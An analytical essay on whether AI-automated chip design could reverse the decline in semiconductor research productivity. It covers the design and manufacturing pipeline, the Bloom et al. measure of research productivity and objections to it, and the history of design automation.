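# Could AI-automated chip design reverse the decline in semiconductor research productivity?

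## How a chip is designed and made, and the claim about automating it

A semiconductor chip is a piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits built from transistors, tiny switches that turn current on and off. Since the 1960s, manufacturers have put more transistors on a chip every few years at roughly the same cost per chip. Engineers call this trend Moore's law, after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who described it in 1965. The trend has weakened. According to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, the cost per transistor began to level off around 2012. Each doubling of transistor density has also taken more research effort than the one before, so research productivity (the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it) has fallen.

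AI systems now do part of chip design, including for the chips that run AI. Some of the people building these systems think automated design could reverse the decline in research productivity, and that better chips would lead to better AI, which would then design better chips. How plausible this is depends a good deal on which tasks "designing a chip" covers, and on how much else has to happen before a design becomes a working chip in a data centre.

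### From first idea to data centre

AMD's MI455X, a 2026-generation AI processor, has 320 billion transistors spread over 12 pieces of silicon, called dies, with memory alongside them in the same package. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the making of a chip like this into thirteen stages, which together take several years. The stages overlap, and a problem in a late one often sends engineers back to an early one.

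Chip design starts with a specification. A chip company such as AMD or Nvidia, or a cloud company such as Google, decides what the processor is for and sets targets for its speed, power consumption, area and launch date. Area matters because a larger chip costs more to make. At this point the company also has to tell its suppliers how many wafers and how much memory and packaging it expects to need, or it may not get them.

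Architects then divide the chip into blocks, such as the units that multiply matrices and the caches that keep data close to them. They give each block an area budget and decide how much data has to flow between blocks. They simulate many combinations to see which give the most performance for the space.

Next, engineers write register-transfer level (RTL) code that describes exactly what each block does. The code specifies how data moves between registers, which are small memory elements, and what logic acts on it at every tick of the chip's clock. In most large chips, only about 20 to 30 percent of the RTL is custom, and the rest comes from older designs or ready-made blocks licensed from firms such as Arm and Synopsys.

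Verification means checking, before manufacture, that the design does what the specification says. Engineers simulate the RTL with millions of randomly generated inputs and compare the outputs with those of a reference model. For some critical blocks they use mathematical proof, which covers every possible input but becomes impractical on large designs. Chip companies usually employ more verification engineers than people in any other role. When the tests have covered enough of the design and no known serious bugs remain, the team freezes the RTL. Before the chip is made, software engineers also load the design onto emulators, large machines that imitate the chip at a fraction of its speed, and start up an operating system on them.

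Physical design turns the RTL code into a geometric layout. Synthesis software translates the code into a list of logic gates and their connections. It chooses the gates from a catalogue of small standard circuits, usually supplied by the foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip. Engineers decide where the large blocks go, and other software places millions of gates around them and routes the wires, through as many as 19 layers of metal in a high-performance AI processor. After each major translation, another program checks that the new version still behaves like the old one. Nearly all of these tools are electronic design automation (EDA) software from three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

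Engineers run a final round of checks, called signoff, to confirm that signals arrive on time, every part of the chip gets enough voltage, and the layout obeys the foundry's manufacturing rules. The manual for those rules can run to more than a thousand pages. Engineers then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

From here on the work is mostly physical. The layout becomes a set of masks, which act as stencils for light. Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis and a co-author of the primer, said in a March 2026 interview that a 3 nm wafer needs about 70 masks. Around 20 are for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest features. An advanced mask set costs tens of millions of dollars. The foundry then processes the wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many dies, through thousands of steps that deposit material, expose it to patterned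 light and remove the unwanted parts. Wong and colleagues say this takes three to four months in their overview of the stages, but their fuller account gives eight to twelve weeks from tape-out to first silicon. Customers can pay for priority to save several weeks.

Processors and memory need such different manufacturing methods that they cannot share a piece of silicon, so a memory maker such as SK Hynix produces the memory dies separately, stacks them and runs wires vertically through the stack. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can supply data fast enough to keep an AI processor busy. Advanced packaging then joins the processor dies and the HBM stacks on an interposer, a base layer with very dense wiring. AI processors use several dies partly because they have outgrown the largest area a lithography machine can expose at a time, which is 26 by 33 millimetres.

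When the first packaged chips come back, engineers connect them to test boards and look for faults. The first version rarely goes into production. Firmware can work around some bugs, but others need a respin, a corrected version that requires new masks and another manufacturing run, which adds months. Once a version is good enough, the company runs chips hot, typically for 72 to 168 hours, to find the ones that would fail early. It also sorts them by speed and switches off defective sections, so a partly faulty chip can still be sold as a slower model. The processors then go onto boards and into racks. One system in use, Nvidia's NVL72, links 72 B200 processors in a rack that gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat, and operators can join four to eight of these racks into a larger machine.

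### Who does what, and three kinds of research

Very few companies both design and manufacture chips. Intel does, but Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Broadcom are "fabless", meaning they design chips and pay another company to make them. For the most advanced chips, that company is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. According to Stanford University, TSMC had over 60 percent of the world's contract chip manufacturing in 2024 and 90 percent of its advanced chip manufacturing. The Stanford review calls design "primarily an intellectual task" and fabrication "primarily a physical effort". An advanced factory can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build.

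Similarly, the term "chip research" covers different kinds of work, done by different people in different firms, with different ways of testing whether an idea is good.

One part is designing chips, as above. Its product is a file, and until tape-out nearly all the testing happens in software.

Another part is developing a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as 3 nm. The number once measured the smallest feature on the chip but is now just a label. Engineers at foundries simulate new transistors in software, then make test wafers, measure the results and adjust the recipe. As they learn, they issue successive versions of a process design kit, a package of files and rules that specifies what the factory can make in a form chip design software can use. The earliest versions rest on simulation alone, version 0.5 adds measurements from early test silicon, and version 1.0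 is fit for production. For example, early customers of Intel's 18A process had version 0.3 in September 2022, Intel released version 1.0 in July 2024, and its first 18A processors reached the market in January 2026.

Chipmaking also depends on factory machines that neither the chip designer nor the foundry develops alone. The best known is the EUV lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Patel explains that a laser hits a falling droplet of tin three times, the last time hard enough that the tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors, mainly from the German firm Zeiss, direct that light onto the patterned mask and then onto the wafer. The mask and wafer move quickly in opposite directions during this process, and successive layers must line up to within about 3 nanometres. Early machines cost about $150 million and current ones cost $300 million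 to $400 million, but throughput and alignment have improved by more than the price has risen. The improvement came from research in optics, mechanics and precision manufacturing at ASML and its many suppliers, with little contribution from chip design.

These fields overlap. Foundries now judge a proposed process change by its effect on a whole chip, and Apple, Nvidia and AMD have departments that work with TSMC on custom versions of the standard circuits. Wong and colleagues estimate that this improves performance, power or area by up to 15 percent over the standard catalogue. Even these customers see only how the resulting transistors behave, not the temperatures and chemistries used to make them. So when a new processor outperforms its predecessor, part of the improvement may come from architects who found a better arrangement of transistors and part from process and equipment engineers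 who improved the transistors themselves, and the product's sales figures can't be used to separate the two contributions.

### The claim and its premises

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, the founders of Ricursive Intelligence, previously created AlphaChip at Google. AlphaChip is an AI system for arranging the components of a chip, and Google used it on several generations of its own AI processors. Ricursive Intelligence (2025) announced its launch in December 2025 with $35 million in funding, and said it aimed to close a "recursive self-improvement loop", in which AI improves chips and the better chips improve AI. The analyst Jon Peddie, in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, reported that by January 2026 the company had raised $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion and had fewer than ten employees.

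Their argument is mainly about time. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview with both founders, Mirhoseini said that AI methods change faster than anyone can design chips for them, so nobody can properly develop a model and its chip together. If design were much faster, the two could evolve together, with each chip giving more useful computation to the model that helps design the next. Goldie added that Ricursive hopes to let chip companies operate without a design team, as foundries let them operate without a factory. Sequoia led the company's first funding round, so it has a financial stake in whether the founders are right. Its *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts design time at 18 to 36 months for a 5 nm or 3 nm chip, and human labour at roughly 50 to 70 percent of the design cost. By November 2026 Ricursive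 had also trained its own language model. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* announced the release of a general-purpose version of the model behind its design platform and called this a start on the loop between models and chips.

The full claim, that automated design could reverse the decline in research productivity and set off such a loop, depends on five premises.

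1. AI can do most design work to the required standard. That work includes verification and physical design as well as writing RTL, and the standard is high, because a bug that survives to tape-out can cost a new set of masks and months of delay.

2. Design takes up enough of the lead time for its automation to matter. Lead time is how long one chip takes from first idea to use. It differs from cadence, which is how often a new chip appears: a company with overlapping projects can launch a processor every year even if each one takes three years.

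3. Design is a large enough part of the research behind hardware progress. If most of the progress comes from new process nodes and new machines, even free and instant design would leave most of the research bill where it was.

4. Better designs become more computing power without waiting for factories and capital. A design that gets more computation out of the same wafers could do this. One that depends on extra wafers, memory or packaging has to wait for somebody to build the capacity.

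5. The gain feeds back into AI strongly enough to compound. More computing power has to make AI sufficiently better at improving chips that each round of gains sets off another of at least similar size. Otherwise the rounds shrink and the process tails off.

Not all the benefits people expect from AI in chip design depend on all five. A company that wants to spend less on design only needs the AI to do the work well enough. If it also wants to deliver chips sooner, design has to account for a substantial part of the delivery time. Reversing the decline in research productivity is a broader claim because it covers all the research behind better hardware, including work at foundries and equipment makers. The loop also requires the new designs to reach data centres in quantity and the added computing power to improve AI enough to justify its cost.

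Wong, Patel and a third colleague call the idea of AI accelerators creating superhuman designs for future accelerators the most exciting development their industry has seen in decades. But Patel expects chip manufacturing to limit the growth of AI computing power, and by 2028 or 2029 he expects the limit to be the number of EUV machines that ASML can build.

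## Research productivity in semiconductors: how it is measured and what a reversal would be

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured the decline in research productivity by comparing how fast technologies have improved with how much research went into improving them. It covered crop yields, medicine and the US economy as a whole, but its leading example was computer chips.

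### The 18-fold fall

The definition of research productivity given earlier, the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, comes from Bloom and colleagues. If 10,000 effective researchers keep chip density growing at 35 percent a year, and ten years later it takes 20,000 to sustain the same growth rate, research productivity has halved.

The numerator is a percentage because many economic models assume that a fixed number of researchers can improve a technology by a fixed percentage every year. Bloom and colleagues wanted to test this assumption. If it were true, research productivity would stay constant.

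The denominator of the ratio is research spending divided by a wage, here the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Spending includes researchers' pay and the machines, materials and software they use. Dividing it by the wage gives the number of effective researchers, so a company that spends $100 million when graduates earn $50,000 has 2,000 effective researchers, however many it actually employs. Adjusting spending only for inflation would make a team of fixed size appear to grow, because graduate pay tends to rise faster than prices as an economy grows.

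For chips, Bloom and colleagues added up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment from around the world, including Intel, Texas Instruments and Samsung. The total therefore includes research on processes and machines as well as on design. They took the growth rate from Moore's law, under which the number of transistors per chip doubles every two years, and assumed it was constant from 1971 to 2014. This rate is 35 percent a year with continuous compounding, or 41 percent with annual compounding.

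Over those 43 years the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Since density kept growing at the same rate, research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. At that rate it halves about every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort each decade to maintain that growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept the 18-fold figure in the version published in the *American Economic Review*.

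How much research to count is partly a matter of judgement, because electronics companies also work on things other than denser chips. Semiconductors accounted for about 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8 percent by 2010. Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with several counts of research. For the "narrow" counts, they multiplied each firm's R&D by the semiconductor share of its patents. For the "broad" counts, they included all R&D spending by chip specialists and used patents only to estimate the chip research of conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba.

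| Research included | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Average change per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | −6.8% | 10.3 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | −4.8% | 14.5 |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and some newer specialists at half weight | 11-fold | −5.6% | 12.3 |
| Broad, with the same firms at half weight | 26-fold | −7.6% | 9.1 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | −13.6% | 5.1 |

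The Intel row is weak evidence of falling research productivity, because the 347-fold fall mostly reflects Intel's growth from a start-up into a very large company. In 1971 Intel was three years old and accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research.

The annual figures also make chips look like a worse field for research than they are. Research productivity in the US economy as a whole fell more slowly, by 5.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015, but the economy was growing far more slowly too. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research gets harder as a technology advances, so a technology that advances quickly also gets harder quickly. They express this as

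*growth rate = α × A^(−β) × S*

where A is the level of the technology (here, chip density), S is the effective number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly the work gets harder. For the US economy β is 3.4. For chips it is only 0.2, which means that each doubling of density raises the research effort needed for the next one by about 15 percent. (The inverse of β, about 5, is the returns to research, which matter for the loop between AI and chips.) Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and 15 percent compounded 21 times is close to the 18-fold rise in effort. If this model is right, anything that speeds up progress in chips, including AI, will also bring on the harder problems sooner.

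### Objections to the measure

One weakness of this measure is that Bloom and colleagues assumed the growth rate of density, one of the two terms in the ratio, instead of measuring it each year. But if growth slowed, the decline in research productivity was even steeper. Had growth halved by 2014, productivity would have fallen 36-fold instead of 18-fold. To cancel the decline, growth would have had to rise 18-fold, to more than 600 percent a year, which nobody thinks happened.

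The assumption does hide the timing of the decline, because all the variation in measured productivity comes from spending. *Eroom's law strikes again*, a Soft Machines blog post that uses the same data, shows inflation-adjusted research spending rising exponentially until about 2000, leveling off, and rising again from 2010. The 6.8 percent rate is therefore an average over four uneven decades, and it would be a mistake to treat it as constant in projections.

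Soft Machines also objects to measuring output by transistor count, because users care about computing power. Until the early 2000s the two rose together. Smaller transistors used proportionally less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling, so manufacturers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster. When this pattern broke down, transistor counts kept doubling but performance did not keep up. The computing power of microprocessors grew 52 percent a year until 2003, 23 percent a year from then until 2011, and 9 percent a year from 2011 to 2014. Soft Machines estimates that the inflation-adjusted R&D spending needed to double performance rose by about 18 percent a year. The post calls its method "a bit crude" because it uses unsmoothed yearly figures, but smoothing seems unlikely to turn an 18 percent rise into a fall. Measuring performance instead of transistor count therefore makes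 the decline in research productivity steeper, at least for general-purpose processors. The performance of AI chips has held up better because they do many calculations in parallel and can make better use of extra transistors.

The number of researchers may also have grown because the industry now develops more kinds of product. If twice as many researchers work on twice as many kinds of chip, the total has doubled even though no kind of chip has become harder to improve. Several economists made this argument about the whole economy in the 1990s, which is one reason Bloom and colleagues looked at individual technologies. It partly applies to semiconductors too, because chip companies have moved into products such as car electronics and television chips. The narrow count is meant to correct for this, and it still gives an 8-fold fall. However, patent shares are only a rough guide to spending,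 since companies may patent more heavily in some fields than in others.

The blog Nintil tried a cleaner test with the same data. It questioned the inclusion of companies such as Broadcom and Analog Devices, which do not make record-density chips, and noted how much of the total R&D spending came from Intel. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's R&D spending rose 6.7-fold while AMD's rose 2.4-fold. Yet from 2016 to 2020, AMD's processors became about six times faster on a common benchmark, while Intel's became only one and a half times faster. This suggests that some of the decline in research productivity could be due to Intel becoming less efficient. However, the comparison overstates AMD's advantage, because AMD had given up its factories and could draw on TSMC's manufacturing research, and because it had started well behind Intel.

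Nintil then left out the chip designers and counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, whose work has little to do with product variety. Their effective number of researchers still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil takes this as a match for the narrow count, but the narrow count took 43 years to rise 8-fold, rather than 20. If density grew at its usual rate, research productivity fell by about 10 percent a year. Some of that fall probably reflects TSMC's growth from a small base, like Intel's after 1971, as TSMC took over manufacturing that other companies had once done themselves.

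Duplicated effort could also make research look less productive. If two teams pursue the same idea, doubling the number of researchers produces less than double the ideas. Bloom and colleagues allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. With an exponent of 0.75, the 18-fold rise counts as about a 9-fold rise in useful effort, and research productivity falls by about 5 percent a year. With an exponent of 0.5, which they consider extreme, productivity still falls fourfold. They note that economists have no agreed value for the exponent, and that it could be above one if researchers learn enough from each other.

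"Decline" may be the wrong word. In absolute terms, chip researchers have become vastly more productive, since density rose about three-million-fold while effort rose 18-fold. Productivity appears to fall only because the measure uses percentage growth, and Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Nintil suggests that steady percentage growth from ever-increasing effort may simply be how research normally works, in which case there may never have been a healthy state for AI to restore. However, this does little to support the claim that automated design will set off a loop in which each generation of chips improves the next, because such a loop needs exponential growth, which now takes more research effort to achieve.

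### Do rising returns to R&D contradict the decline?

Other economists have found that R&D became more effective over the same period. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, linked the research spending of US manufacturing firms to the productivity of their individual sites between 1976 and 2018, using more than 670,000 observations from Census Bureau data. In the years up to 1991, firms that spent 10 percent more on R&D were about 0.1 percent more productive the following year. From 2008 to 2018, they were about 0.19 percent more productive. The results were nearly the same when the economists used only the variation in spending explained by tax credits, which makes it less likely that the link arose only because productive firms spent more on research. Under a common assumption about how fast research becomes obsolete, the gross return on R&D rose from 8.8 percent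 to 23.5 percent.

They also ask why R&D spending has grown. If research productivity really falls by several percent every year, managers should notice and cut back.

I think both sets of findings can be true because they measure different things.

Ando and colleagues measure what a firm gains from its own research, while Bloom and colleagues measure how fast the technology advances. These measures can differ because a firm can gain a lot by replacing a rival's product with a slightly better one. Ando and colleagues estimate that research now becomes obsolete at about 32 percent a year, up from 12 percent, and accept that the return may not have risen once this obsolescence is subtracted. They also concede that narrow technical areas can become "fished out", and give the number of transistors on a processor as their example.

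Chip companies had a good reason to keep spending on research even as a given improvement became more expensive to find, because their growing market also made that improvement worth more. Worldwide chip sales rose from $139 billion in 2001 to $630.5 billion in 2024, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025).

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, similarly separate ideas from growth. They find that firms now get more patents per unit of research, but that average growth has declined after accounting for patents. This matters less for chips than for economy-wide claims about ideas, because researchers can measure chip density and performance directly instead of inferring progress from patents or sales.

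The finding that semiconductor research productivity is declining holds up well, but the rate of decline is less certain. Excluding counts dominated by a single fast-growing company, estimates based on transistor density range from about 5 to 8 percent a year.

### Spending and performance since 2014

Bloom and colleagues' series ends in 2014. Later figures are not fully comparable, but they give some idea of what has happened since.

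US chip companies' R&D spending has kept rising. It reached $70 billion in 2024, and the Semiconductor Industry Association puts average growth since 2001 at 7.5 percent a year. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, by the association's research director (LaRocca 2026), reports a record $76.8 billion for 2025. These figures are in current dollars, so they overstate the rise in research effort. In the wage data that Bloom and colleagues used, graduate pay rose about 3.3 percent a year between 1995 and 2015. If pay has kept rising at that rate, the effective number of researchers at US chip companies has grown by about 4 percent a year since 2001. That is slower than the long-run 6.8 percent, though the estimate leaves out TSMC, Samsung, ASML and every other foreign company.

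Worldwide R&D spending is harder to measure. TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* reports that Intel spent $16 billion in 2023, 16 percent of the industry's total, which implies that the industry spent about $100 billion. TechSpot, using TechInsights data, reported that the 20 largest companies alone spent nearly $99 billion in 2024, 17 percent more than the year before. Nvidia's spending rose 47 percent that year, to $12.5 billion, and TSMC's rose 8.8 percent, to $6.4 billion.

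By 2025 Nvidia had overtaken Intel and was spending about a third more on R&D, according to figures in Asia Business Daily's *Spent More in Crisis*. Samsung ranked first in the same figures, at 37.7 trillion won, or more than $25 billion. TechSpot's figure for Samsung a year earlier was $9.5 billion. Most of the gap exists because the larger figure covers the whole company, including its phones and televisions. Bloom and colleagues had the same problem with conglomerates, and it can easily outweigh a few years of real change.

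The industry can probably afford to keep increasing its research spending for some time. LaRocca reports worldwide semiconductor sales of $795.6 billion in 2025 and a projection of $1.5 trillion for 2026. US companies' research spending reached a record in 2025, but it fell from about 22 percent of their sales in 2024 to 18 percent because sales grew much faster.

The most relevant output measure for AI is how much computing a dollar buys. The research group Epoch AI collected data on 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on) released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years for all of them, and every 2.1 years for those that machine-learning researchers used. Using prices and sales of 24 AI chips, Epoch AI also found that the performance an average dollar bought rose 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years.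 The figure was still current in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November.

The evidence for this apparent acceleration is thin. The later figure covers only 12 quarters, and nearly all the improvement came in one jump. Performance per dollar grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The earlier estimate of the doubling time for machine-learning GPUs is also uncertain, and its range of 1.5 to 3.1 years includes the new rate. A comparison over a longer period suggests that the pace is not new. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years, or a doubling about every 1.7 years.

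Price also reflects factors other than research. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers more than three times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB200, partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners close to cost, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's profit margin. Both of Epoch AI's studies also use the peak performance listed on specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach.

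With these caveats, research productivity in AI chips can be roughly estimated. Between the 2006–2021 period and the 2023–2025 period, the continuously compounded growth rate of performance per dollar rose by about 20 to 40 percent, depending on the choice of starting GPUs. If research effort grew 4 percent a year, it would have risen by about 55 percent over the 11 years between the midpoints of those periods. Research productivity would then have fallen by 10 to 25 percent, or 1 to 2.5 percent a year.

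This is a much slower decline than 6.8 percent, but the calculation divides progress in AI chips by the research of the entire US industry. Nvidia's budget suggests that research on AI chips has almost certainly grown faster than research across the industry, so counting only AI chip research would show a steeper decline. The data are consistent with a decline that has slowed in this part of the industry, but they do not show that it has stopped.

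### What a reversal could mean

"Reversing the decline" could mean that progress per human researcher rises. If a company replaces half its engineers with AI and keeps up its pace, progress per engineer doubles, even if the AI costs more than the engineers it replaced.

A more demanding version of a reversal is more progress per dollar of research spending, including the cost of the AI. On this measure, a company that replaces $50 million of salaries with $50 million of computing has gained nothing. This version is also the closest to what Bloom and colleagues measured, because their effective researchers are units of spending. At the pay growth assumed above, the $70 billion that US chip companies spent on research in 2024 comes to about 560,000 effective researchers. That is more than the companies' entire workforce, which was somewhere between 430,000 and 510,000 people according to the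 Semiconductor Industry Association's figures. Some of the difference is due to high pay, and the rest is spending on equipment, software, test wafers and other things that companies would still need if they employed fewer engineers.

Measured research productivity also depends on who pays for the AI. Bloom and colleagues note that when an idea from another field helps chipmakers, it appears in the data as higher research productivity in chips. AI would have the same effect. A chip company's R&D budget includes what it pays to use a model, but not the billions that an AI developer may have spent creating it. If the developer charges less than the full cost, measured research productivity in chips will rise partly because some of the spending has moved to another industry.

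Finally, a reversal could mean that chips improve faster, which is what the loop between chips and AI requires. Cheaper research makes this possible but does not guarantee it, because a company could take the savings as profit instead of funding more research. Chips could also improve faster without higher research productivity if the industry spent more on research. Growth in computing power is a poor guide to how fast chips are improving. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, but performance per dollar is growing only 1.49-fold, and the rest comes from customers buying more.

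### How many years would automation buy?

Suppose the industry spends $100 billion a year on research, and AI does half of that work at a tenth of the cost. The automated half now costs $5 billion instead of $50 billion, so total spending falls by 45 percent, to $55 billion. If chips keep improving at the same rate as before, research productivity rises to 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8 times its previous level, and progress per human researcher doubles.

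A 1.8-fold gain would be remarkable by the standards of the past 50 years. But if the underlying decline continues at 6.8 percent a year, research productivity will be back where it started after about nine years. With the narrow count's 4.8 percent, it would take about twelve. The result depends heavily on how much of the work AI can take over:

| Share of research spending that AI takes over, at a tenth of the cost | Gain in research productivity | Years of decline offset, at 6.8% a year |
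|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1-fold | 1.4 |
| 25% | 1.3-fold | 3.7 |
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 8.8 |
| 75% | 3.1-fold | 16.5 |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 24.4 |

If the industry put the savings back into research, chips would improve faster for a while. In the model that Bloom and colleagues use, with research spending otherwise growing as it has in the past, density would at first double about every 13 months instead of every 24. Faster progress would use up the easier improvements sooner, so the doubling time would lengthen to about 18 months after ten years and 21 months after twenty, and gradually return to 24. Chips would end up permanently about nine years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. The model ignores physical limits and the time it takes to build factories, so its projections for the early years are optimistic.

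All of this assumes that AI does the same research for less money. If it also found ideas that people would have missed, or made it worth testing thousands of designs where engineers now test a few, progress would speed up and the gains would be larger than in the table.

A one-off gain of this kind would not change the trend. To stop research productivity from falling, AI would have to cut the cost of research by about another 6.8 percent every year. Cheaper AI could not do this for long. Once AI does half the work for $5 billion out of a total of $55 billion, making it ten times cheaper saves only $4.5 billion, which offsets about 15 months of decline. Even if the AI were free, the remaining $50 billion would limit the total gain to a doubling of research productivity, which offsets about ten years of decline. After that, research productivity would hold steady only if AI kept taking over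 more of the work, so that the share it cannot do halved every decade, from 50 percent to 25 percent and then to 12.5 percent.

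## Earlier design automation and its effect on cost and progress

In the early 1970s, engineers drew circuits by hand, draughtsmen turned the drawings into layouts, and people used knives to cut the mask patterns out of sheets of red film. They looked for mistakes by pinning large plots to a wall and checking them by eye. Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002) describes how software took over most of this work within about two decades. Chip design has been through several rounds of automation, which give some idea of what another round might do to cost and progress.

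### What each wave took over from engineers

Circuit simulators were among the first design automation tools. In 1972 a group at the University of California, Berkeley released SPICE, which calculates the voltages and currents in a circuit, so engineers could find faults before the chip was made. According to *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, a history by Intel insiders (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016), SPICE could handle a few hundred transistors at a time at Intel, and engineers there did most of their other design work with pencil and paper.

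Automatic placement and routing spread in the 1980s, when chips had too many components for people to arrange and wire by hand. Intel used a Berkeley program called TimberWolf for its 386 processor. The program makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. Early on, it also keeps some that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre arrangement. The method seemed chaotic to Intel's engineers, but it produced good layouts.

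Placement software needs regular parts, which standard cells provide. Intel's engineers had sized transistors individually and used clever tricks to save space. These tricks mattered less after Intel moved to CMOS, the type of circuit most chips still use, so it switched to a library of ready-made gates. This gave engineers less freedom but allowed software to do the layout.

Logic synthesis automated the choice of gates. In the early 1980s, a team at General Electric wrote software to turn logic equations into a list of connected gates and tried it on an existing circuit of about 70 gates. The result was 30 percent smaller and 30 percent faster than the manual design. One of the inventors recalls in Electronic Design's *Technology X* that designers didn't believe a computer could beat months of their work in a few hours. To convince them, the team had to write another program that drew the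 result as a conventional diagram.

Intel shifted much of its processor design work from engineers to software within three generations of chips. For the 286, released in 1982, engineers wrote a functional model of the chip and translated it into gates and transistors themselves. For the 386, software produced most of the control logic, while engineers still designed the parts that moved and processed data. The 486 had 1.2 million transistors, more than four times as many as the 386, and Intel set out to automate the whole path from RTL to layout. The alternative was to hire more people, but Intel's managers doubted that they could find, train and manage a team much larger than the roughly 100 people who eventually did the work.

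From the 1990s, companies also designed less of each chip themselves, because they reused and licensed more blocks. Hamid (2012) wrote in *Design Reuse without Verification Reuse Is Useless* that reused blocks could make up more than 90 percent of a chip's gates. Hamid, whose company sells verification tools, complained that checking all these blocks had become the new constraint.

Gelsinger and colleagues describe a general pattern in which someone built a tool whenever a task became too painful, starting with drawing layouts and moving up towards logic and architecture. At each level, tools for checking the work usually came well before tools for doing it.

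### The design productivity gap

By 1997 many people in the industry thought these tools were falling behind. *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, which the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) published that year, estimated that the number of transistors on a leading-edge chip was growing 58 percent a year, while design productivity (how much circuitry an engineer can complete in a given time) was growing only 21 percent. The difference became known as the design productivity gap.

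To make up the difference, a company would need about 30 percent more designers every year. At that rate, a team of 100 would grow to about 1,400 in ten years. But the roadmap's design group thought teams became inefficient above 250 to 300 people and warned that "a crisis is approaching".

Later accounts usually give smaller numbers. *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013) puts annual growth at about 40 percent for transistors per chip and 20 percent for design productivity, and attributes these figures to a 1997 warning from Sematech, an industry research consortium. At those rates, a design team of 100 would grow to fewer than 500 in ten years. The 58 percent figure corresponds to a doubling every 18 months, but the number of transistors in Intel's processors grew by only about 39 percent a year, from 2,300 in 1971 to 3.1 million in 1993. The estimates of design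 productivity were no more reliable. *Design and test* (Howard, 1998), a commentary on the roadmap by a researcher at Lucent Technologies, called the available measures "still rudimentary".

The crisis didn't happen. *Out of the Verification Crisis* (Foster, 2021) attributes this to better design automation and the market in reusable blocks. Foster works for a company that sells design tools, but the explanation fits what happened at Intel and elsewhere.

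Foster (2017) is much less convincing when he says, in *Trends in Functional Verification*, that design productivity has grown by five orders of magnitude since 1985. He bases this figure on the number of transistors that factories produce and the number of electronic engineers, so it counts every copy of every chip. If a phone maker sells twice as many phones, its engineers appear twice as productive without designing anything new.

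### Design cost with and without the tools

The industry's roadmap became international in the late 1990s, as the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), and its design group tried to put a price on the tools. Its model, which first appeared in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001), is simple:

*design cost = (gates on the chip ÷ gates per designer-year) × cost of a designer-year*

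The example was a handheld organiser chip with 3 million logic gates. The research firm Gartner Dataquest estimated that a designer could complete 91,000 gates a year in 2001, so the chip needed 33 designer-years. At about $457,000 per designer-year, including overheads and software, the design cost $15 million. In 1990 a designer could complete only 4,000 gates a year. At that rate the same chip would have needed 750 designer-years and cost $342 million.

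The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Design* (2009) extended the series:

| Year | What changed | Gain | Gates per designer-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point: design in RTL | – | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Design teams do their own automatic placement and routing | 39% | 5,550 |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block from RTL to layout | 64% | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 340% | 40,000 |
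| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 39% | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from RTL to layout | 64% | 91,000 |
| 2003 | Integrated verification tools | 38% | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Modelling at a level above RTL | 60% | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 200% | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical cores on one chip | 100% | 1,200,000 |

This is a 300-fold gain in 19 years, or about 35 percent a year. (The chapter's text gives 39.6 percent, which doesn't match its table.) By 2009 the example was a 31.6-million-gate chip for a portable device. In the model, designing the chip's hardware cost $15.7 million, compared with about $1.8 billion without the improvements made between 1993 and 2007. Software for the chip cost another $29.6 million.

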